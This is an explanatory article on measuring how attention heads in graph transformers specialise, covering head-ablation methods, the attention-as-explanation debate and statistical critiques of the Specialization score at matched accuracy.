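# Measuring specialisation and agreement among attention heads, and comparing the interpretability of architectures at matched accuracy

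## What these measures are for and what they are applied to

A neural network turns an input into an output through many arithmetic steps, using numbers learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. Even the people who built a network usually cannot say why it gave a particular output. Interpretability researchers try to find out, mostly by examining the network's internal parts. A smaller branch of the field tries to score how hard a given network will be to interpret, so that researchers can rank designs.

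*DARTS-GT* (Chakraborty and Minary, October 2025) proposed two such measures, the Specialization score and the Focus score. Both apply to graph transformers, a family of networks that chemists and biologists use on molecules and proteins, and both start from a component of these networks called the attention head.

### Attention heads and graph transformers

A graph here is a set of points (nodes) with links (edges) between some pairs of them. In a molecule, the atoms are the nodes and the bonds are the edges. The network stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each node and updates it at each layer. An attention head determines how much each node's update depends on each of the other nodes.

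In this example, a graph has three nodes in a chain, A–B–C, like the two carbons and the oxygen of ethanol without its hydrogens. The head multiplies each node's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update A, the head takes the dot product of A's query with each node's key and scales it by a constant. Here, the resulting scores are 0 for A itself, 1 for B and 2 for C. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

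| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for A's query | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight, dense attention | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Weight, sparse attention | none | 1 | none |

If the three values were the single numbers 1, 2 and 4, A would receive their weighted sum, about 3.2, most of it from C. A is said to "attend to" C with weight 0.67. Repeating this for B and C gives a three-by-three table of weights, called the head's attention matrix. A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, so in a second head A might attend mainly to B. The layer then mixes the heads' outputs, adds the result to each node's old vector and passes the sum through another small network.

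The last row of the table shows sparse attention, the other common arrangement, in which a node can draw only on its neighbours in the graph rather than on every node. A has just one neighbour, so its weight is 1 whatever the head has learned. Only B, in the middle, has more than one neighbour, so only its weights can vary. (Some designs also link each node to itself.) The gap between the number of dense and sparse weights grows quickly with the size of the graph. For a molecule of 23 atoms and 25 bonds, typical of the ZINC benchmark, a dense head produces 529 weights and a sparse head about 50.

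A graph transformer is a stack of such layers with a graph as its input. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the older graph neural network, in which each node repeatedly gathers messages from its neighbours. A transformer does the same on a graph where every node neighbours every other. Some hybrid designs keep attention dense but add a bonus to the attention scores of nearby nodes, and others run message passing between neighbours alongside attention. Graph transformers therefore differ a good deal in what a head is free to do, and a score computed from heads will partly reflect that freedom.

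### Loss and accuracy

Loss and accuracy are the two kinds of performance figure used throughout this subject. Loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and it can be calculated for each input. Accuracy is the share of inputs the network gets right. Suppose a molecule is toxic and a classifier gives toxicity a probability of 0.9. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.11. If someone disables a head and the probability falls to 0.6, the loss rises to 0.51, but the answer is still correct, so accuracy does not change. Measures of a head's importance on one input tend to use loss because it can show effects that accuracy misses.

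Comparing models "at matched accuracy" means comparing models that score equally on whichever metric the task uses, and many graph benchmarks use a metric other than accuracy. For MolHIV, a set of 41,127 molecules with yes-or-no labels, the standard metric is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive molecule gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For Peptides-struct, where the task is to predict numerical properties of peptides, it is the mean absolute error, and lower is better.

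### Why anyone wants a number

Researchers usually inspect a transformer by drawing its attention matrices as heat maps. This works for a graph of three nodes, but one peptide that Chakraborty and Minary examine has 209, so each dense head produces a heat map of 43,681 cells, and there is one heat map per head per layer for every input. Chakraborty and Minary argue, about graph transformers in particular, that visualisation provides no metric, and that without a metric there is no way to compare one model's interpretability with another's.

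They also object that the pictures mislead. In the three-node example, if C's value were close to zero, C would contribute almost nothing to A despite its weight of 0.67, but the heat map would look the same. On the 209-node peptide, in a hybrid model named GPS, the head whose removal raised the loss most (by 0.317) had a mostly dark map, while removing a head with a much more colourful map raised it by only 0.113. In a plain graph transformer, the pattern on the same peptide was roughly the reverse. These results come from a single molecule, but Chakraborty and Minary also checked a whole test set for their own model, correlating how diffuse each head's attention was with how much its removal mattered. The median correlation was only 0.17, and the values for individual graphs ranged from −1 to +1, so a viewer who judges a head's importance by the look of its map will often be wrong.

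El and colleagues' results suggest a different reason to use such measures. On graphs where linked nodes tend to belong to different classes, two variants of dense attention reached comparable accuracy in apparently different ways. In one, nodes attended mostly to themselves. In the other, all the nodes attended to a few "reference" nodes. The models were tiny, with at most two layers and two heads, but the result makes it plausible that accuracy alone can't show which of two models is easier to understand.

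Chakraborty and Minary use Specialization to assess whether we can tell which components of a model matter, and Focus to assess whether those components point to the same part of the input. Specialization measures how unequal the heads' effects are, and Focus measures how far the most important heads concentrate on the same nodes. For example, if a prediction of toxicity depends on a few heads that all single out the same cluster of atoms, a toxicologist can check whether that cluster is a known toxic group. If forty heads matter about equally and each favours different atoms, the toxicologist has no obvious place to start.

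Chakraborty and Minary go further and say that the typical values over a dataset indicate "which model is easier to interpret at matched accuracy". That is a claim about whole architectures, and the scores alone are not enough to support it. It also requires models that perform equally well and some reason to think that the scores measure how easy a model is to interpret.

### What "interpretable" might mean

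Comparing the interpretability of architectures requires saying what interpretability means. Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers routinely called models interpretable without doing so. The paper distinguishes several meanings of the word, three of which are kinds of transparency.

*Simulatability* means that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in the whole model in reasonable time. A short decision tree meets this standard, but a very deep tree or a linear model with thousands of inputs does not. No graph transformer of useful size comes close, and a high Specialization score does not bring one closer. Even if three heads account for nearly all of what attention contributes, the other layers still involve too many calculations to work through by hand.

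*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, one branch of a decision tree might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A statistic about heads helps somewhat here, because an analyst who knows which heads matter knows which ones to explain first. But the statistic doesn't show whether an explanation exists. If a single head dominated every prediction, Specialization would be high even if that head computed something no chemist recognised.

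*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably converges to a unique solution. Scores computed from a finished network do not measure this kind of transparency.

Lipton distinguishes all of these from *post-hoc explanation*, which gives useful information about a prediction without showing how the model works. A typical example is a map of the pixels or atoms to which an output is most sensitive. Lipton warns that post-hoc explanations can be plausible but misleading, so anyone who offers one should state its objective and show that the explanation meets it. This warning also applies to focus, which is partly post-hoc because a set of nodes on which the important heads agree looks very much like a highlighted region.

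Lipton wrote, "To be meaningful, any assertion regarding interpretability should fix a specific definition". The most defensible definition for the two scores is the ease of locating the heads and nodes behind a prediction. Chakraborty and Minary come close to this definition when they say that their metrics characterise the complexity of interpretation and do not establish that one model is absolutely superior. Locating a part is a step towards decomposability, but it can fall well short of understanding.

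### From pictures to interventions

Researchers first took an interest in individual heads in language models, where the input elements are tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of nodes. The studies from 2019 to 2022 are now dated, and their models are small by present standards, but researchers working on graphs still use the same methods and debate the same questions.

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) tested each of the 144 attention heads in BERT, then a leading language model, as a crude grammar detector by checking which other word the head weighted most for a given word. One head linked verbs to their direct objects correctly 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed-distance guess, but no head did well at grammar overall. The study also gave an early warning that heavy attention need not have much effect on the output. In some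 middle layers, more than half of all attention went to a punctuation-like separator token, yet changing that attention barely affected the output. Clark and colleagues suspected that heads attend to the separator when their usual function does not apply.

Two other groups removed heads and found that most were expendable. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed the heads of a translation model one at a time. Of the 96 heads in the part that reads the source sentence, only 8 changed translation quality significantly when removed, and for 4 of those, removal improved it. They could remove about 20% of heads at once from the translation model, and 40% from BERT, before quality dropped noticeably. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of 48 heads, which lowered BLEU, the standard translation score,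 by 0.15 points. They kept training the network while they pruned it, so the remaining heads could adjust, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. The heads that lasted longest were largely those with recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's subject.

Researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, showed that replacing a model's attention weights with very different ones often leaves its prediction unchanged. In their example, a classifier judges a film review negative with most of its weight on the word "waste", and moving that weight to "was" leaves the output at 0.01. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed the most-attended item and found that the model's decision usually stayed the same. They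 concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of an item's importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the swapped weights did not come from a trained model. Jain and Wallace had altered them separately for each input, detached from the parameters that normally produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a whole model to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. This was still possible, though the differences in attention were less extreme. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processed each word without context. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform ones and 0.700 with the imitator's, so the original weights did carry information about which words mattered. On one medical dataset, however, the imitator's weights worked just as well. They also distinguished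 between a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to a human reader, and a *faithful* one, which accurately describes what the model did. Evidence against one is not evidence against the other.

The argument then became less urgent. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) pointed out that if the aim is to identify the most important inputs faithfully, methods designed for this already exist, so there is no special reason to use attention. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) tested with human subjects whether attention helps people trust and rely on a model, using only tasks where attention does track importance, and concluded that it could not serve as an explanation. The 2019 dispute was mostly about recurrent and similar networks with one or two attention layers, so it gives reason to be suspicious of transformer heads but provides no measurements of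 them.

This dispute led researchers to prefer intervention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a shift from observing correlations to testing causes, in which researchers change a head or remove it (ablation) to learn whether it matters. Chakraborty and Minary brought this approach to graph transformers. They use ablation to select the heads, but Focus then takes its nodes from the attention weights, so the older dispute still applies to that half of their method.

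Recent work still finds specialised heads among many dispensable ones, and has begun to explain why. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which the data contain a known number of hidden features. With modified forms of softmax that let irrelevant heads stop contributing, the model needs roughly one head per feature, and the rest can be removed. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites newer causal studies in which a head's effect depends on context and on the other heads present. Michel and colleagues had judged each head by its average effect over a test set, which can hide a head that is decisive for a few inputs and has no effect on the rest. Chakraborty and Minary therefore compute their scores for each graph before summarising over the dataset.

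## Scoring how much each head matters

The Specialization and Focus scores both start from the head deviation, which is Chakraborty and Minary's term for the change in a model's loss on one input when one head stops contributing. To measure it, the experimenter has to decide what replaces the head, which outcome to record and how to account for the other heads. Each choice can change which heads look important.

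### Head deviation

For an input graph G with correct answer y, the deviation of one head is

δ = loss(prediction for G without the head, y) − loss(prediction for G with the head, y)

The loss is the usual one for the task, such as cross-entropy for classification or absolute error for regression. In the earlier toxicity example, disabling a head raised the loss from 0.11 to 0.51, so that head's deviation is 0.4.

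Chakraborty and Minary compute the deviations as follows:

1. Run the trained model on every test graph and record the loss for each.
2. Choose one head and set its output to zero for every node, before the layer combines it with the outputs of the other heads.
3. Change nothing else. All other parts of the network keep their weights, and there is no retraining.
4. Run the test graphs again and subtract the first loss from the second for each graph.
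5. Restore the head and repeat with the next one.

Their model for MolHIV has eight layers with four heads each, so 33 passes over the test set give 32 deviations per molecule.

Step 3 rules out retraining because retraining would let other heads take over the missing head's function, as probably happened when Voita and colleagues kept training while they pruned. Head deviation shows whether this trained model relies on a given head, whereas a score computed after retraining would show whether the architecture needs that many heads.

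Step 2 is easy to get wrong because a layer joins its heads' outputs end to end and then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Any slice of the layer's final output therefore contains a little of every head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a slice after the mixing, and compared this with zeroing before the mixing on a simple copying task in GPT-2 small, an old language model with 144 heads. The two sets of head scores were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their top-five lists had no head in common. Chakraborty and Minary correctly describe zeroing before the mixing, but it is worth checking that head scores from other sources were computed this way before reusing them.

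A negative deviation means that the loss fell when the head was removed, so the head was pushing the prediction away from the right answer on that input. This doesn't show that the head is useless in general. For example, if a head always makes a classifier less confident, removing it makes the classifier more confident. That lowers the loss when the classifier is right, so the deviation is negative, but raises the loss when the classifier is wrong, so the deviation is positive.

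Chakraborty and Minary rank heads from the most positive deviation to the most negative. If three heads have deviations of 0.30, 0.02 and −0.25, the third comes last even though it affects the prediction far more than the second. They use the absolute value when they want only the size of the effect.

### What to put in the head's place

Researchers use three main replacements for a head's output. *Zero ablation* uses zeros, *mean ablation* uses the head's average output over a dataset, and *resample ablation* uses the head's output on some other input.

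Suppose a head's output is a single number that averages 5 and is 5.2 on the current input. Zero ablation removes the whole 5.2, while mean ablation removes only the 0.2 specific to this input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, uses this decomposition to explain why the two methods measure different kinds of importance. A head that supplies the same constant to every input can have a large deviation under zero ablation, because later layers were trained with that constant present, but it has none under mean ablation. Mean ablation is therefore more useful to a toxicologist who wants to know what in a particular molecule led to the prediction.

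Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. They prefer resampling to both. Activation patching, the general technique, overwrites part of a network's internal state with values saved from another run, which lets the experimenter choose what differs between the two runs. Swapping "The Colosseum is in" for "The Louvre is in" tests for components that handle the landmark, but not for those that only register that the sentence is in English. A chemist could similarly replace one atom in a molecule with another, so that each node still has a counterpart. Two molecules picked at random usually differ in size, so resampling is harder to apply to graphs than to sentences of equal length.

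The main objection to crude replacements is that they put the network into states that never occurred in training, and those unfamiliar states may themselves cause the damage. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found some evidence of this for a related method, which adds random noise to the network's encoding of a word. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which it should complete with "Mary". On intact sentences, the heads that copy the right name gave it 0.58 of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", these heads divided their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. When they instead replaced that "John" with "Mary", which leaves a normal sentence, the heads behaved as usual, with the names' roles swapped. The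 two methods also identified different sets of important heads. Zhang and Nanda did not test zero ablation, but they raise the same concern about it.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) use pairs of true and false statements to place each intervention on a scale, where +1 leaves a component's true-or-false signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. The positions of zero and mean ablation on this scale vary from prompt to prompt. If the same is true of graph transformers, a head's deviation could be larger on one molecule than on another partly because setting the head to zero is a stronger intervention there.

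Zero and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five most important heads for a set of maths word problems from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. But *Thinking Sparks!* reports that the versions of mean ablation tested there often failed to distinguish between groups of heads, and it uses zero ablation instead. Zero ablation is also the easiest to apply consistently across architectures, since it needs no reference dataset or paired inputs. That is a fair reason for Chakraborty and Minary to use it, but a ranking of heads deserves more trust if it also holds under mean ablation.

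### Which outcome to record

Head deviation uses the loss. The main alternatives are accuracy and the logit, the raw score a classifier gives an answer before converting scores into probabilities.

Accuracy is the worst measure for this purpose because, as the toxicity example showed, it misses any effect that leaves the answer unchanged. Averaging over many inputs helps, but not when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying examples right and none of the arithmetic examples. Accuracy can't fall below 0%, and near 100% the model can lose a good deal of confidence without changing an answer. The log-probability of the correct answer, which is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, still varied in both cases. Heimersheim and Nanda add that accuracy can also exaggerate a head's importance. If many heads each contribute a little, the one that happens to push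 the answer over the threshold appears responsible for the whole effect.

Researchers generally prefer to measure a head's effect on the difference between the logits of the correct answer and a chosen wrong one. Transformer components add their outputs together, so each one tends to shift a logit by a fixed amount, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. Adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Loss has a milder form of the same problem, since it barely moves when the model is already very confident. Logit difference can also mislead, since it can rise when the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the correct answer's logit doesn't rise.

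Scoring heads by their effect on the raw probability of the correct answer can miss heads that work against that answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name started with a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Raw probability therefore missed a head already known to work against the correct answer, while the logit difference detected it.

Regression tasks such as Peptides-Struct have no logits, so a head can be scored by how much removing it changes either the error or the prediction itself. If the true value is 2.0 and removing a head moves the prediction from 1.9 to 2.1, the absolute error stays at 0.1, so the head deviation is zero even though the prediction changed by 0.2. Head deviation measures how much a head helps the model predict accurately. Recording the change in the prediction as well shows which heads affected it, whether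 or not they made it more accurate.

### Cheaper scores read off attention

Ablation requires a separate run for every head. A score based on attention weights needs only an ordinary run, because the model already computes those weights. Chakraborty and Minary tested one such score, attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention.

For each head, they added up the attention each node receives from all the nodes, then divided by the total so that the shares sum to one. The entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is each node's share. With three nodes, equal shares give the maximum entropy of 1.10, and shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.64. For each test graph in Peptides-Struct, they ranked the heads by entropy and by head deviation and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This correlation is +1 when the orders match and −1 when they are reversed.

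The median correlation was weak (0.167), with a standard deviation of 0.437 across graphs. High entropy means diffuse attention, so the positive median indicates that heads with diffuse attention mattered slightly more, if anything. Chakraborty and Minary interpret the sign the opposite way, but their main conclusion, that entropy cannot replace ablation, doesn't depend on that interpretation.

The wide spread does not justify their further conclusion that the relationship changes fundamentally from graph to graph. Their Peptides-Struct model has two layers of four heads, so each correlation compares two rankings of eight items. If the rankings were unrelated, the correlations would still have a standard deviation of about 0.38 (1/√7), so chance alone would produce most of the observed spread. The simpler interpretation is that entropy and importance are largely unrelated in this model.

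The test covers one model on one dataset, and the result might differ for a model with more heads. It also covers only one sense of "concentrated". If every node attended only to itself, each row of the attention matrix would be as concentrated as possible, but all nodes would receive equal attention and the entropy would be at its maximum.

Other scores that need little compute take account of a head's output as well as where it attends. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning text that tries to hijack a language model. For each input, they multiply three quantities, none of which requires ablation: how far the head's output points towards one answer or the other, the head's share of its layer's output, and the layer's share of the whole. But when they removed the six heads with the highest scores, the classifier's F1 score (a measure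 of detection quality that runs from 0 to 1) fell by only 0.014 for heads chosen on correctly detected attacks and 0.009 for heads chosen on correctly passed harmless prompts. They suggest that other heads compensated. That is possible, but they report no comparison with removing six random heads, so the score may have picked heads that matter little. The score also leaves out any influence a head has through later layers, which ablation includes.

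### Heads that cover for one another

Ablating one head at a time can miss important heads when they duplicate each other's work. Suppose two heads both detect a nitro group and either one is enough for the right prediction. Removing either head alone changes nothing because the other is still there, so both get a deviation of zero, although removing them together would ruin the prediction. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, whose output stays on as long as either input is on. Kadem and Zheng conclude more generally that when components interact, importance is not a fixed property of any one of them.

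When Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time in early pruning experiments, most removals made no significant difference. Those heads may still have contributed, since removing enough heads together lowered translation quality.

Later layers can also compensate for a missing head, an effect called self-repair. An early example came from the study that first mapped how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. Removing the heads that normally copy the right name caused "backup" heads to copy it instead. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a 2023 paper that named this the Hydra effect found that self-repair restored about 70% of the lost contribution. A head that contributed 1.0 would then appear to contribute 0.3, so its measured effect would be detectable but much too small.

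Ahmad and colleagues argue that in many cases of "repair", the network does not detect the damage and respond to it. They gradually varied the strength of a key signal in four language models and measured what later components contributed to the answer. Of the 81 components they examined, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. These "counterweights" were already opposing the signal in the intact model, so weakening the signal also weakened the opposition, which made the loss look smaller than it was. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach behaved this way. The linear relationship held only within the range of signals that normally occur in the models.

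*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that counterweights may not be the whole explanation. It removed ten retrieval heads (heads that retrieve earlier information) one after another from Pythia-410M, a small language model. The opposition from certain later heads almost disappeared, much as Ahmad and colleagues would expect, but the contribution from backup heads also grew. Blocking only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not cause the same response, so the backup heads must depend partly on indirect routes.

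Under either explanation, some heads matter more than their head deviation scores indicate. The evidence comes from language models, but the same could happen in graph transformers, which also add each layer's output to a running total that later layers read. The bias may also differ between architectures. A two-layer model has far fewer later heads to compensate for an early one than a 16-layer model does, so a comparison of their head deviations could partly reflect that difference.

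Removing heads in groups avoids some of these problems. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, sorted heads into communities by how closely one head's weights match up with another's. Removing a single community reduced a model's ability to copy from earlier text by 94.7%. The effect of a group can also differ from the sum of its members' individual effects. When Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring layers of a damaged network at once, the largest effect was typically at least 20% bigger than the sum of the separate effects. These layers were the small networks between attention layers, but the same can happen with heads.

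Testing every group of heads is usually impractical because there are so many. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs alone. For a model with 1,152 heads, *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) removed random sets of about 5% of the heads 200 times, then fitted a regression to estimate how much each head contributed to the changes in accuracy. This needs far fewer runs than removing each head individually, and it scores each head while various others are missing. However, the regression assumes that effects add up, so it would still miss much of the interaction between two heads that duplicate each other. Testing every group is feasible in small graph transformers such as Chakraborty and Minary's Peptides-Struct model, whose eight heads can form only 255 groups.

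A narrower check is whether one head's effect stays the same when another head changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that altering one head at a time generally cannot establish this, because the two heads never change independently in the same run. Their test alters the earlier head, then measures how much the output changes when the later head's normal value is swapped for a replacement. For one pair of heads in GPT-2 small, the later head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Single-head scores can therefore be reliable even in a network known for self-repair. Kadu and colleagues call this result exploratory, and it concerns one well-studied connection.

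### Controls with random heads

Removing parts of a network usually hurts its performance somewhat, but removing supposedly vital parts sometimes doesn't. We can't conclude much from either result without removing other heads for comparison.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examines Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells, on the task of predicting which genes change their activity when researchers suppress another gene. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched known regulatory links between genes, then removed heads from the top of the list and measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

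| Heads removed | Performance | p-value for the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | – |
| Top 5 | 0.704 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.704 | 0.94 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 | 0.60 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 | 0.10 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 | below 10⁻⁸ |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 | 0.005 |

Removing 20 random heads made a difference, while removing the 50 heads selected by the ranking did not, so the ranking had apparently selected heads that mattered less than average for this task. Without the random heads for comparison, the result would have suggested that the model had enough spare heads to lose 50 without any effect. The ranking was based on attention patterns, so this is another case of attention failing to identify the heads that matter, not evidence against rankings based on ablation.

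The effects are small, since even removing random heads lowered performance by only 0.007. The baseline of 0.704 is also the figure that Kendiukhov reports for predictions read from the attention weights of layer 13. If the ablation runs used those predictions, removing heads in later layers could not have affected them, because information flows from earlier layers to later ones. That would explain why removing all 18 heads of layer 14 left performance exactly at the baseline. The attention patterns that best matched known gene regulation were mostly in late layers, while the random heads could come from any layer, so the comparison may partly reflect layer depth.

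A control that matches the layers deals with this problem, and Huang used one alongside an ordinary random control. Huang split the copying examples in half and used one half to choose the five heads with the largest effects. On the other half, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 0.051 for 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. None of the random sets matched the chosen five. Testing on separate examples matters because the largest of 144 noisy numbers will look large even if the heads are all alike.

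Huang then used the arithmetic examples to test whether the five heads mattered especially for copying or for everything the model does. The first result was suggestive (p = 0.078), but a larger repeat was weaker (p = 0.274). A head can therefore pass a random control and still have no special connection with the task. Huang's controls also reuse the scores from single-head removals, so they need almost no extra computation but cannot detect redundancy. Removing whole sets at once is more informative. In the Llama experiment, removing the top five heads cut performance on the maths problems by about 40%, compared with 6% for five random heads. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) extends this by removing heads cumulatively in ranked order, with five random orders for comparison.

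Head deviation needs a slightly different control because it ranks heads separately for each graph. A single graph cannot be split into halves, and the top five heads have larger deviations than random ones by construction. The experimenter can instead compare the loss from removing the top five heads together with the loss from removing five others together, on the same graph and from the same layers where possible. This test is weak in a model with only eight heads, because any two sets of five share at least two heads. Removing one or two heads at a time and trying every alternative would work better there.

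## Summarising specialisation in one number

Measuring head deviations produces a list of numbers for each graph, one per head. Chakraborty and Minary turn each list into a single figure by taking its standard deviation, which they call the Specialization score:

Specialization = √[ Σ(δᵢ − δ̄)² / n ]

Here δᵢ is the deviation of head i, δ̄ is the average deviation, and n is the number of heads across all the model's layers. A model's score on a dataset is the median over the test graphs, so a few unusual graphs have little influence on it.

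Chakraborty and Minary variously take a high score to mean that "few heads carry causal load", that importance is concentrated, and that heads are easy to distinguish by their effects. A low score means that heads act interchangeably. The standard deviation measures how far apart the heads' effects lie, so it arguably measures distinguishability, but it does not reliably measure whether few heads carry the causal load.

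### Why the standard deviation misleads

The standard deviation of head deviations can rank models in the wrong order when it is used to measure concentration. For example, two models with four heads each might have head deviations of (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) on some graph. A measure of concentration should rank the first model higher, because all of its deviation comes from one head, while the second model's is split between two. But the standard deviation is 0.43 for the first model and 0.50 for the second.

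The same problem arises with other numbers of heads. If every head has a deviation of either 1 or 0, the score is √[f(1 − f)], where f is the share of heads that matter, and it is highest when half of them do. In a model with eight heads, the score is 0.33 if one head matters, 0.50 if four do, and 0.33 again if seven do. A model that depends on one head therefore gets the same score as a model that depends on all but one.

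Some algebra shows where the trouble comes from. If no deviation is negative, then

Specialization² = (T² / n) × (1/N − 1/n)

where T is the sum of the deviations and N is the effective number of heads, meaning the number of equally important heads that would give the same concentration. Only N measures how few heads carry the load. Going from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0, 0) doubles N, which lowers the score, but it also doubles T, which raises the score by more. If the total had stayed at 1, with deviations of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), the score would have fallen to 0.25 and the ranking would have been right. So a difference in Specialization between two models is a difference in concentration only if T and n are the same in both.

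T depends on the loss. In a regression task, multiplying the target values by ten multiplies the absolute error, every head deviation and T by ten. Scores from a regression dataset and a classification dataset are therefore not comparable. Even on one classification dataset, T depends on how confident the model is. Suppose that removing a head lowers the logit of the correct answer by 2, relative to the only wrong answer. If the correct answer was ahead by 2, the cross-entropy loss rises by 0.57. If it was ahead by 6, the loss rises by only 0.016. Two classifiers matched on accuracy could each depend on a single head in this way, yet the less confident one would score 36 times higher on such inputs.

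The score also depends directly on the number of heads. A single head with a deviation of 1 among heads that do nothing gives 0.43 in a model with four heads, 0.33 with eight and 0.17 with 32. The last two are the sizes of Chakraborty and Minary's own models for Peptides-Struct and MolHIV. Adding idle heads leaves the load on a smaller share of the heads, but it lowers the score. (Some software also divides by n − 1 instead of n by default, which raises the score by 7% for eight heads and by less than 2% for 32.)

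A low score is ambiguous too. Deviations of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0) both give zero, although every head is vital in the first case and removing any one head has no effect in the second. The difference matters for hybrid models such as GPS, which runs message passing alongside attention. Chakraborty and Minary note that it is unclear which of the two accounts for GPS's performance. If message passing accounted for most of it, all the head deviations would be close to zero and GPS would get a low Specialization score. A reader following their guidelines would then conclude that its heads were equally important, although they hardly mattered. Reporting the average deviation next to the score would reveal this.

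The standard deviation can still be computed when some deviations are negative, but its meaning changes. Deviations of (−1, 0, 0, 0) score 0.43, the same as (1, 0, 0, 0), even though in the first case no head helps the prediction and one makes it worse.

Finally, the score is calculated separately for each graph, so it cannot detect whether a head has the same role across molecules, which is what specialisation means in the everyday sense. If one head, chosen at random for each molecule, had a deviation of 1 and the rest had 0, the median score would still be 0.43.

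### Alternatives that measure concentration

Several older statistics measure how unequally a total is divided. In the formulas below, pᵢ is head i's share of the total, δᵢ/T.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | standard deviation ÷ average |
| Gini coefficient | 2Σ(i × δᵢ) / (nT) − (n + 1)/n, with deviations sorted from smallest to largest |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ |
| Hoyer sparsity | (√n − A/B) / (√n − 1), where A is the sum of the absolute deviations and B is the square root of the sum of their squares |
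| Effective number of heads | 1 / Σ pᵢ² |

A lower entropy or effective number means more concentration, as does a higher value of any of the other measures. The next table lists their values for five sets of deviations.

| Head deviations | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Gini | Entropy | Hoyer | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.43 | 1.73 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
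| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 4 |
| (0.01, 0, 0, 0) | 0.004 | 1.73 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, −0.4, 0, 0) | 0.32 | 12.8 | 6.75 | undefined | 0.59 | 0.02 |

All five alternatives rank the first row as more concentrated than the second, and none of them changes if the loss is rescaled. When no deviation is negative, the coefficient of variation equals √(n/N − 1) and Hoyer sparsity equals (√n − √N)/(√n − 1). Three of the five can therefore be converted into one another if the number of heads is known, so there is little point in reporting all three.

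The measures differ in how they respond to idle heads. The coefficient of variation can reach √(n − 1), so its maximum rises with the number of heads, n. Hoyer sparsity runs from 0 to 1 for a model of any size. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how few parts of an image classifier contribute to each decision. But if two heads are equally important and the rest are idle, Hoyer sparsity is 0.59 in a model with four heads and 0.91 in a model with 32. The effective number is 2 in both cases, so it is a direct measure of how many heads a person would have to study.

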